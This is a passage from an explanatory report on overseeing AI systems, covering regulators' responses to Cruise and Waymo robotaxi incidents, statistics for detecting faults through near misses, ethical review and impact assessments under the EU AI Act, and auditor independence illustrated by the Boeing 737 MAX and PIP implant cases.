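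Counting crashes would probably never have exposed the fault in Cruise's driverless cars. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million driverless miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles. Investigators found the fault by working out what the software had done in one crash, which required the company's complete records.

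The UN requirement for retrievable data would let officials obtain a car's record without relying on a video call, but they would still need the maker's help to interpret it. Interpretation may become harder as developers move to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions. Japan has warned the UN group that the root cause of a crash in such a system can be difficult to find.

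The DMV had taken a milder measure that August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. This reduced exposure to whatever was wrong, but the remaining cars ran the same software on the same streets.

### Waymo on the freeways in 2026

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo halted freeway rides. TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

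It happened again in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. A video of it spread widely online. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no collisions resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

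California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because the cars kept entering places where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. It will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

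California's order has no force in other states. Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway rides everywhere some days later, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By 30 November the company had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

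The DMV acted within days, removing one type of road from Waymo's operational design domain and leaving the rest of the service running. Waymo's cars still drive on California's city streets, where most of the evidence for their low crash rate comes from. A regulator that could only allow or ban the whole service might have hesitated to act over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

Monitoring worked less well between May and November. Waymo had changed its software and told NHTSA, the DMV had required corrections, and cars still drove into a closure six months later. A recall of a robotaxi fleet usually means that the company sends new software to its own cars, sometimes within hours. The recall notice records the change but doesn't prove that it worked. The June update may have fixed one way of misreading a closure while the November cars failed in another way, but only Waymo's records could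 settle that.

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025, including several times after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall that December. Because the school district owned the cameras, it could check for itself whether the company's fix worked. Few public bodies have a comparable way to monitor cars on freeways at night.

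Before lifting the ban, the DMV could require 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it meets. By the formula for harmless uses in a row, Waymo would then need about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Its driverless cars can't collect that record on California freeways during the ban, but the order doesn't appear to cover testing with a safety driver. If 100 supervised cars each passed one closure a night, they would reach 3,000 in a month, as long as the safety drivers let the software make its own decision until the last safe moment. Waymo could also simulate the closures its cars entered.

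Neither the DMV nor Waymo has published such a threshold. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether "effective corrective action" means a new software version or evidence that the new version works. The earlier correction failed, which is a good reason to ask for that evidence.

### Counting near misses

Reports under the federal crash-reporting order would not have covered the November incidents if, as Waymo says, there were no collisions. The incidents were still a serious warning, because the next car to enter a closure might have hit a road worker. A regulator that waits for crashes before acting loses most of the time available to prevent them.

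A calculation shows how much time. Suppose an event normally happens *m* times over some distance, and a fault doubles the rate, so that it happens 2*m* times. Random variation in such counts is about √*m* at the normal rate and √(2*m*) at the doubled one. With the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detection as in the mammography example, the difference has to satisfy

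2*m* − *m* ≥ 1.645 × √*m* + 0.842 × √(2*m*).

Dividing by √*m* gives √*m* ≥ 2.84, so *m* must be at least about 8. The fleet has to drive far enough to expect about eight events at the normal rate.

The table applies this to two fleets. One has 50 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, which is a plausible first stage. The other drives 550,000 miles a day, about as much as Waymo did in the spring of 2026. The death rate is the rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, the injury rate is Waymo's own, and the near-miss rate is invented.

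| Event that doubles in frequency | Normal rate | Miles needed | 50 cars | Fleet of Waymo's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 740 million | 270 years | 3.7 years |
| Crash with an injury | 0.67 per million miles | 12 million | 4.4 years | 3 weeks |
| Near miss | 1 per 10,000 miles | 80,000 | 11 days | 3.5 hours |

Only near misses, of these events, are common enough in a small first stage to guide the decision whether to expand. Injury crashes are a good measure for a large fleet as a whole, but a much weaker one for a single city, a new type of road or the latest software version.

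Monitoring near misses helps only if they predict crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety indicators to the UN group. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the research, which used data from human drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would hit if neither changed course or speed, had an AUC of 0.832.

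Those are good scores for such simple measures, but the test was fairly easy, since cars that are about to crash are usually close to something. The test also doesn't show that a fleet with twice as many near misses will have twice as many crashes. Automated cars may also fail differently. For example, a Waymo driving down an empty closed lane could keep a safe distance from other vehicles while heading toward workers. Regulators therefore need to count rule violations, such as entering closures or passing school buses, as well as close calls between vehicles.

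Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether a car had left its operational design domain, whether a system had failed, and whether remote staff had helped, which would give such counts some of the context they need to be useful. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes periodic reports so that a regulator can spot trends and investigate them.

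Companies have reasons to resist monitoring. A firm that looks hard for near misses will find more of them and may seem more dangerous than a careless competitor. The Alliance also worries that in the United States, lawyers for injured people could obtain a company's internal safety analyses and use them in court. It wants legal protection for these documents, which would encourage frank analysis but weaken lawsuits.

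American aviation adopted a compromise in the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns with the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for driverless cars could protect a company's analysis of why a car entered a closure, while requiring the company to give regulators the video, the time, the place and the software version. The protection would not cover the facts of a crash, so Cruise would have had to report the dragging.

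## What ethical review adds to safety testing

Ethical review considers whether the risks found in safety testing are acceptable, whether the people affected have agreed to them, and whether AI should be used for that purpose at all. For example, a regulator with every video and software log from a driverless fleet could count the people its cars hurt, but would still have to decide how safe the cars must be to be allowed on the roads, and whether the company may put cyclists at greater risk to protect its passengers.

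### One set of figures, several verdicts

Suppose a driving system would cut the number of people injured on a city's roads each year from 100 to 60.

| People injured each year | Human drivers | Driving system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside cars | 80 | 30 | 50 fewer |
| Outside cars | 20 | 30 | 10 more |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 fewer |

A utilitarian would approve the system because it reduces total harm. Injuries outside the car are often more serious than injuries to occupants. If each injury outside the car counts as much as *w* injuries to occupants, total harm changes by 10*w* − 50, so the system still reduces total harm as long as *w* is less than 5.

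Someone who starts from individual rights would object that people outside the cars never agreed to the extra risk and get nothing in return. On this view, fewer injured passengers can't make up for more injured cyclists. But an absolute right against added risk would also rule out a new bus route, so most people who hold this view accept small risks and ask how large the new one is. If a million people in the city walk or cycle, each person's yearly chance of injury rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000, and crash data can't show whether that increase is small enough to accept.

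Whether the system is fair depends on the size of the groups. If a million people travel by car and another million walk or cycle, injuries per million fall from 80 to 30 among car users and rise from 20 to 30 among walkers and cyclists. The system makes the risks equal and greatly helps the group that was worse off. If only 250,000 people walk or cycle, both groups start at 80 injuries per million, but the rate falls to 30 for car users and rises to 120 for walkers and cyclists. It also matters whether the groups overlap. Someone who goes to work by car and walks home may gain overall, while someone too poor to use the cars only takes on more risk.

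Reviewers can also ask for a different design. If slower driving near crossings brought injuries outside the cars back down to 20, passengers would lose a little time and nobody would be in more danger than before. But nobody can see the problem unless the company counts injuries to passengers separately from injuries to people outside the cars. Waymo does this, and by its own figures its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so it doesn't face this dilemma at present.

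### An accurate program that overlooked sick patients

The best-known medical example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital.

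The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital used that prediction as a score for need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

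A tester who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the program. Finding the flaw required asking what the program was for and whether cost was a reasonable stand-in for need. The remedy was technical. The researchers worked with the maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

Outside researchers discovered this after the program was in wide use. Their study is good evidence that ethical questions can expose serious faults, but it doesn't show that an ordinary committee would have asked those questions before release.

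### The forms that review takes

Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the US, can refuse a study or demand changes. That gives them more power than most other ethical reviewers of AI, but over a narrower set of questions. Under US federal rules, boards should weigh the risks to a study's own participants but not the possible long-term effects of applying its results. A board could therefore approve the development of a care-allocation program because analysing old records seems harmless, without considering the patients whom hospitals would later rank with it.

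An algorithmic impact assessment covers those later effects. Before using a system, an organisation writes down whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and how the organisation will respond. Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment before they automate certain decisions. Their answers to a questionnaire place the system at one of four levels, and the higher levels have stricter requirements, such as having a person make the final decision.

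BS 8611, a British standard for robots, lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, with ways to reduce each one and check that the measures work. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues recommend it as a guide in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. They say assessors should consider everyone a system might affect, including people who never use it, because developers can overlook some of the risks.

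The European Union has written a version of this into law. Its AI Act will require some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a regulator but don't need its approval. The assessment doesn't have to explain who benefits or whether a less risky alternative exists.

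The duty also doesn't cover most of the systems that could physically injure people. As amended in July 2026, the Act limits the duty to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Medical devices and vehicles come under a different annex. Annex III does include safety components that help manage road traffic or supply water and electricity, as critical infrastructure, but the Act exempts them from the assessment.

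| AI system | Where the Act lists it | Is a rights assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device, such as mammography software | Annex I, Section A | No |
| Driverless car | Annex I, Section B | No |
| Safety component in road traffic management | Annex III, point 2 | No |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Annex III, point 5 | Yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services |
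| Deciding who qualifies for public healthcare | Annex III, point 5 | Yes, for the same organisations |
| Pricing health insurance | Annex III, point 5 | Yes, for any organisation |

A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for software that sorts emergency patients, but not for software that only reads their scans. If the sorting software is also a medical device, the hospital probably still needs the assessment, because Annex III lists that use.

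Hospitals have until 2 December 2027 to comply. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, notes that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But organisations may reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut. An emergency department might then write at length about who can see patients' records and say little about which patients wait longest.

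### When hospital AI counts as research

Suppose two American hospitals buy the same FDA-cleared stroke-detection software. The first uses it for every patient and checks its accuracy for internal purposes. The second uses it for a random half of its patients and plans to publish a comparison. Only the second is clearly doing research, which federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The second hospital would normally need a review board's approval and the first would not, even though patients at the first face at least as much risk and other hospitals learn less from its experience.

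British rules similarly distinguish research from "service evaluation". Continuous evaluation blurs this distinction, because a hospital that monitors software for years and shares the results may produce general knowledge without setting out to. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees in England, raised this problem with the National Commission that advised on healthcare AI, asking for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). It has also promised clearer guidance of its own.

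Ethical approval doesn't always require every patient to sign a consent form. Women in the Swedish MASAI trial learned about the trial from their screening invitations and took part unless they opted out. This was reasonable because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Hospitals could do the same when they introduce similar AI software outside a trial.

The EU's AI Act already had rules for testing the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III on real people before release, outside a regulatory sandbox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended these rules to products such as medical devices. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason. The maker must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and may be extended by another six. If the regulator doesn't answer an application within 30 days, the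 test can generally go ahead unless national law requires explicit permission. The Act doesn't create its own ethical review for these tests, but any review required by other laws still applies.

### Why nobody asks the bystanders

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Research ethics rules did not protect her. In the United States, these rules mainly cover federally funded studies and trials of FDA-regulated products, and they protect the people researchers study. A company testing its car on a public road is developing a product, and a passer-by is not its research subject.

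The amended EU law only partly fills this gap. It lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles, with informed consent from the subjects of the test. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the testing, which describes a passenger much better than a cyclist in the next lane. The cyclist also couldn't easily withdraw from the test. Presumably because a collision can't be undone, the law drops the condition, for vehicles, that the maker can reverse the system's decisions.

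Nobody could ask every bystander in a city for consent, so van de Poel's conditions rely partly on a public decision. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission heard hours of public comment and overrode objections from the city's transport and fire officials. The governor appoints the commissioners, and the city had no veto. The Cruise dragging crash happened less than two months later.

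Individual and public decisions can be combined. Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes workshops in which 47 people discussed access to health data for AI research. They compared deciding for themselves, deciding as a group and letting someone else decide, and they often suggested a combination. In a road trial, an elected council could decide whether to admit the cars, and blind residents or others at particular risk could help set the conditions.

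### Whether review changes anything

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review tries to cover the social effects that ordinary review boards leave out. Researchers who want certain grants must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields discusses the answers with them, and the researchers don't receive the money until they complete the process.

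*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the first year of the review, which covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, possible misuse, and representation in the data.

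These results are encouraging, but they rely on researchers' accounts of their own projects. The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure whether harm decreased. The projects were also still proposals, which are easy to change. A company with a finished product and a launch date has much more to lose by acting on reviewers' concerns.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, designed a similar process for the NHS in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022). Developers who wanted access to NHS medical images would first describe the best and worst effects their system might have, then discuss them with patients and members of the public. A committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to release the images, so developers would have a practical reason to take part, as at Stanford. But the study proposes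 a process and doesn't compare products that went through it with products that didn't, so it can't show how much patients would benefit.

Company ethics boards have a mixed record. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its board's advice in 2019 and kept face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the twelve board members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project.

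### What the British public wants

The UK Commission's research suggests that people care about many of the questions that safety tests leave open. The research included online workshops with 26 people from groups that health services often serve badly: young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. According to the MHRA, participants wanted explanations in plain language, the chance to speak to a person and a way to opt out where needed. They saw exclusion as a safety risk because someone who can't use a digital booking system may go without care. Participants with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions.

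The Health Foundation held longer workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff with 78 participants (Ipsos, *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*). Participants put accuracy first, and generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They also wanted human oversight, continuous monitoring and regulators who could intervene. They valued faster care, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes public support as conditional on strong safeguards of this kind.

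The participants' standard for accuracy is higher than the care many patients get from clinicians who are short of time. A regulator who applied it strictly might reject software that would improve on that care. Whether to compare AI with ideal or ordinary care is an ethical choice, much like choosing a careful driver or an average one as the benchmark.

Polls also show that people object to particular uses. The MHRA reports that in a December 2025 survey of 2,214 adults, people were least willing to accept AI that decides which patients get care first. Support for every use fell when no human oversaw the AI. A minority thought it would never be safe enough. North East and North Cumbria NHS's *AI in healthcare report* found wide opposition to AI in mental health, end-of-life and children's care, despite strong support for tools that assist staff.

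Averages hide large differences between groups. Responsible AI UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS* (2026) reports that 46 percent of women and 31 percent of men were anxious about whether the technology was safe and accurate. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a survey of 2,093 adults, found that men and women differed on almost every measure. In the Commission's open call for evidence, 77 percent of patients and members of the public who replied called the current rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 percent of industry respondents called them restrictive.

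Public opinion alone can't settle the ethical questions. A majority might accept a system that puts a minority at risk, and people may change their minds once they have used it. The Health Foundation's review of 32 studies found that most had asked about hypothetical uses. Still, the surveys and workshops give reviewers a good idea of what to ask a developer, including how a patient can reach a human.

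### Ethics washing, delay and inconsistent committees

Critics accuse companies and governments of "ethics washing" when they publish principles or appoint boards to look responsible without changing what they do. In 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the EU's expert group on AI, made this accusation about the group's guidelines, after other members had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". Falco and colleagues argue that lists of principles give little practical help to people designing or running a system. They cite a survey of 84 such lists, of which 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice and fairness.

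The accusation is fair when reviewers can only advise and nobody outside learns what they said. Reviewers are harder to ignore if they can withhold money, data or permission, as at Stanford. Publishing their advice along with the developer's response would also let outsiders see which warnings the developer had rejected.

Delay is a serious objection to ethical review if the system would save lives. In the earlier example of a driving system that prevents 3,000 deaths over three years, each month of delay would mean about 83 more deaths. But review has this effect only if it holds up the release, and a developer can usually begin it while silent trials or track tests are still under way.

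Skipping review can cause longer delays later. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, argues that much of the innovation people hope for can't happen without trustworthy institutions. NHS England's care.data programme, for example, planned to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and other uses, but poorly explained the plan and how to opt out. After a public backlash, the NHS paused the programme in 2014, and the government closed it in 2016. Careful work on consent at the start would have taken much less time.

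Committees also disagree with one another. *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an observational study that needed approval at 43 clinics for American veterans. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months.

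Local differences can justify some disagreement, but probably not that much for an observational study. Since 2020, most federally funded US studies conducted at several sites have had to use a single board. This saves time and produces one decision, though that decision could still be wrong. Boards could become more consistent by publishing their reasons, as courts do, so that later boards could follow them or explain why they disagreed. A board that approved the driving system in the first example would then have to explain why 50 fewer injuries inside cars justified 10 more outside them.

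## Whether auditors are independent and regulators can act

An ethics board usually depends on test results and incident records supplied by the developer, so careful reasoning won't help it if that information is wrong. Someone has to check the information, and a regulator has to act on any problems they find. The value of an audit depends largely on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies and what happens after a bad finding.

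| | Internal auditor | Third party hired by the maker | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker, as employer | The maker, as client | Taxpayers, often with fees from industry |
| What the auditor may see | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract or law allows | Whatever the law allows, if there are enough staff to examine it |
| Standard | Often the maker's own | A published standard, or terms agreed with the client | Legal requirements |
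| After a bad finding | Managers decide what to do | The auditor may refuse a certificate or, if the contract allows, publish | The body may refuse approval, restrict use, fine the maker or order a recall |

Internal auditors can find a fault early, while it is cheap to fix, but the managers who want to launch the product may also decide the auditors' promotions. Device makers' fees also fund part of the FDA's reviews, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its fee to another U.S. regulator.

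### Who pays the auditor

Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, and an auditor can find the fault in 80 percent of the unsafe ones. If the auditor reports every fault it finds, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. If it reports only a quarter of them, for fear of losing clients, that chance is about 8 percent, and a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers left some under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at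 random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company tested its software well enough. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a maker shouldn't choose and pay its own auditor when there is an alternative.

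In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at how nine high-risk auditing regimes in the United States divide the work between government and private firms. They split an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of this work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or the maker's claims were expensive to verify. Government is heavily involved in all three steps for aircraft. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

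For advanced general-purpose AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check a company's governance and security, or run tests that need only the model's outputs. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, though they call this a rough first estimate. By the same criteria, a driverless car would need more public checking than software that measures a heart chamber, because the car can kill people who never chose to use it and its worst failures are harder to test for.

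The main weakness of this argument is that describing who audits what doesn't show which arrangements work. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness. They assume that oversight works well when the type of auditor suits the risk. Aviation, their example of heavy public involvement, also had one of the best-known failures of delegated checking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

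The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey later obtained by a congressional committee, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

Boeing first described a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA was entitled to know about this change, much as California's regulators were entitled to hear about the Cruise dragging. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that although some FAA flight-test staff knew, key certification engineers who needed the information did not.

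In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots and told them how to respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The British proposal to give the MHRA stronger powers is sensible, but the FAA already had the power to ground the aircraft and chose not to. California was much quicker to bar Waymo's cars from freeways, although nobody had been hurt.

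Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers must disclose changes to safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with certification work. The law also directed the FAA to require aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

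These reforms did not solve every problem. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Investigators blamed Boeing's factory controls and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective. This time the FAA capped production of the aircraft, a penalty the company could not treat as a minor cost. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, but only in alternate weeks.

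The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI regulators will probably have to delegate too, but would do best to review for themselves the functions whose failure could kill many people. They also need to be told about every significant change to those functions, because approval of the early version of MCAS did not cover the version on the planes that crashed.

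### Auditing the process and the product

AI systems change far more often than aircraft do. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for auditing AI therefore go out of date almost as soon as they are written. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model and added image features in less than a year, so an audit standard for the first version would soon have missed much of what the product did. Other people can also give a model new abilities by building software around it. In 2023, the program AutoGPT used language models to carry out multi-step plans, which no earlier audit had tested for.

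Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, as accounting boards do for company accounts. Auditors would test a company's products and examine how it collects data, trains its models, makes decisions and monitors those products. People harmed by AI would help decide what auditors look at.

The most serious problem is who would sit on the board. It would need people who understand the newest systems, and many of them work for the companies it would judge. The paper warns about regulated industries gaining control of their own standards. Accounting boards also face political pressure. In 2009, the US board loosened its rules on how banks valued troubled assets, weeks after members of Congress publicly pressed its chairman to do so. A levy on industry could pay for an AI board without letting any one company threaten its budget, but it would not make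 the experts less dependent on industry for jobs.

A constantly changing standard also makes it hard for a small device maker to plan a two-year study. The case for frequent revision is strongest for generative AI and weaker for software with one fixed task, such as finding tumours on mammograms.

Auditing a company's processes can also fail badly if nobody checks the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. European law required a "notified body" to certify the implants. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that governments authorise to assess products, and the maker chooses and pays one. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP's quality system.

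According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP in advance. It never inspected the business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little approved gel for the implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after reports of frequent ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

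The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, which they were unlikely to find without such checks. A Paris appeal court nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

An auditor of AI would make the equivalent mistake by reading a company's testing procedure but never running its software on scans the company hasn't seen. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to check both process and product, so their proposal could avoid this mistake.

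In 2013 the European Commission made a non-binding recommendation for surprise visits. The EU's current medical device law, which has applied since 2021, requires at least one every five years, along with tests of samples. Auditors must rotate, and expert panels examine the evidence for some high-risk devices. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body that audits them. There were too few of these bodies to recertify existing devices under the stricter rules in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to as late as December 2028 to avoid shortages in hospitals.

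### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU also relies on notified bodies for part of its AI Act. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Separately, some organisations that use a system must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment.

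Under the EU's AI Act, who checks an AI system depends on the product. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, the maker assesses its own system, which is an internal audit. A medical device counts as high-risk if device law already requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The notified body checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. Vehicles stay under their own type-approval law, and the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to that law.

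| System | Who checks it before sale | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III use, such as software that sorts emergency patients | Usually the maker, unless the software is also a medical device | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | The vehicle approval authority | No direct duty | No direct duty |

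A maker that substantially modifies a high-risk system needs a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes the maker described in the original one, much as under an American predetermined change control plan.

After release, the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. Medical device makers already report injuries under device law, so the AI Act adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights. Hospitals must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they think it has become dangerous. Authorities can order a maker to fix or withdraw a system and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these rules.

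None of this yet binds the makers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products such as medical devices. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and standards are supposed to specify how makers should measure and demonstrate it. Without them, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

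Companies complained about having to satisfy the AI Act and older product laws at once. The EU responded by moving machinery into the group that includes vehicles, where fewer of the Act's duties apply. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where a product law already contains equivalent ones, and it must ask for standards that cover both. It has until 2 August 2028 to clarify how these limits work, according to Orrick. The requirements begin to apply to medical devices that same day, so manufacturers could get the answer too late to use it.

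Digital rights groups opposed the postponement because it leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. The rules for Annex III uses generally won't apply to systems already on sale when the rules begin, unless the maker substantially modifies those systems. A company therefore has an incentive to release a product in November 2027, just before the rules begin, and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make it safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

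The delay probably does little harm where device law already requires an outside assessment. It matters more for software that ranks patients or controls public services but doesn't count as a medical device, because it may not face a comparable check. The EU could have started the monitoring duties on time. A maker doesn't need an agreed standard of accuracy to record when its system fails, and those records would help the people writing the standards.

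### When the device maker doesn't control the model

A company that builds a generative AI device often uses another company's foundation model. Suppose a device maker tests software that drafts X-ray reports, and the supplier then updates the underlying model. The reports may become less accurate even though the device maker has changed nothing, and its test results apply to a model no longer in use. Eglovitch reports that the FDA's discussion paper lists limited visibility into such models as a risk. The law firm Katten says monitoring may have to cover the supplier's model as well as the device maker's own software.

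According to Covington, the FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to these updates, and mentioned contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give six months' notice and keep the old version available until the device maker has tested the new one. A small device maker may struggle to get such terms from a supplier with millions of other customers.

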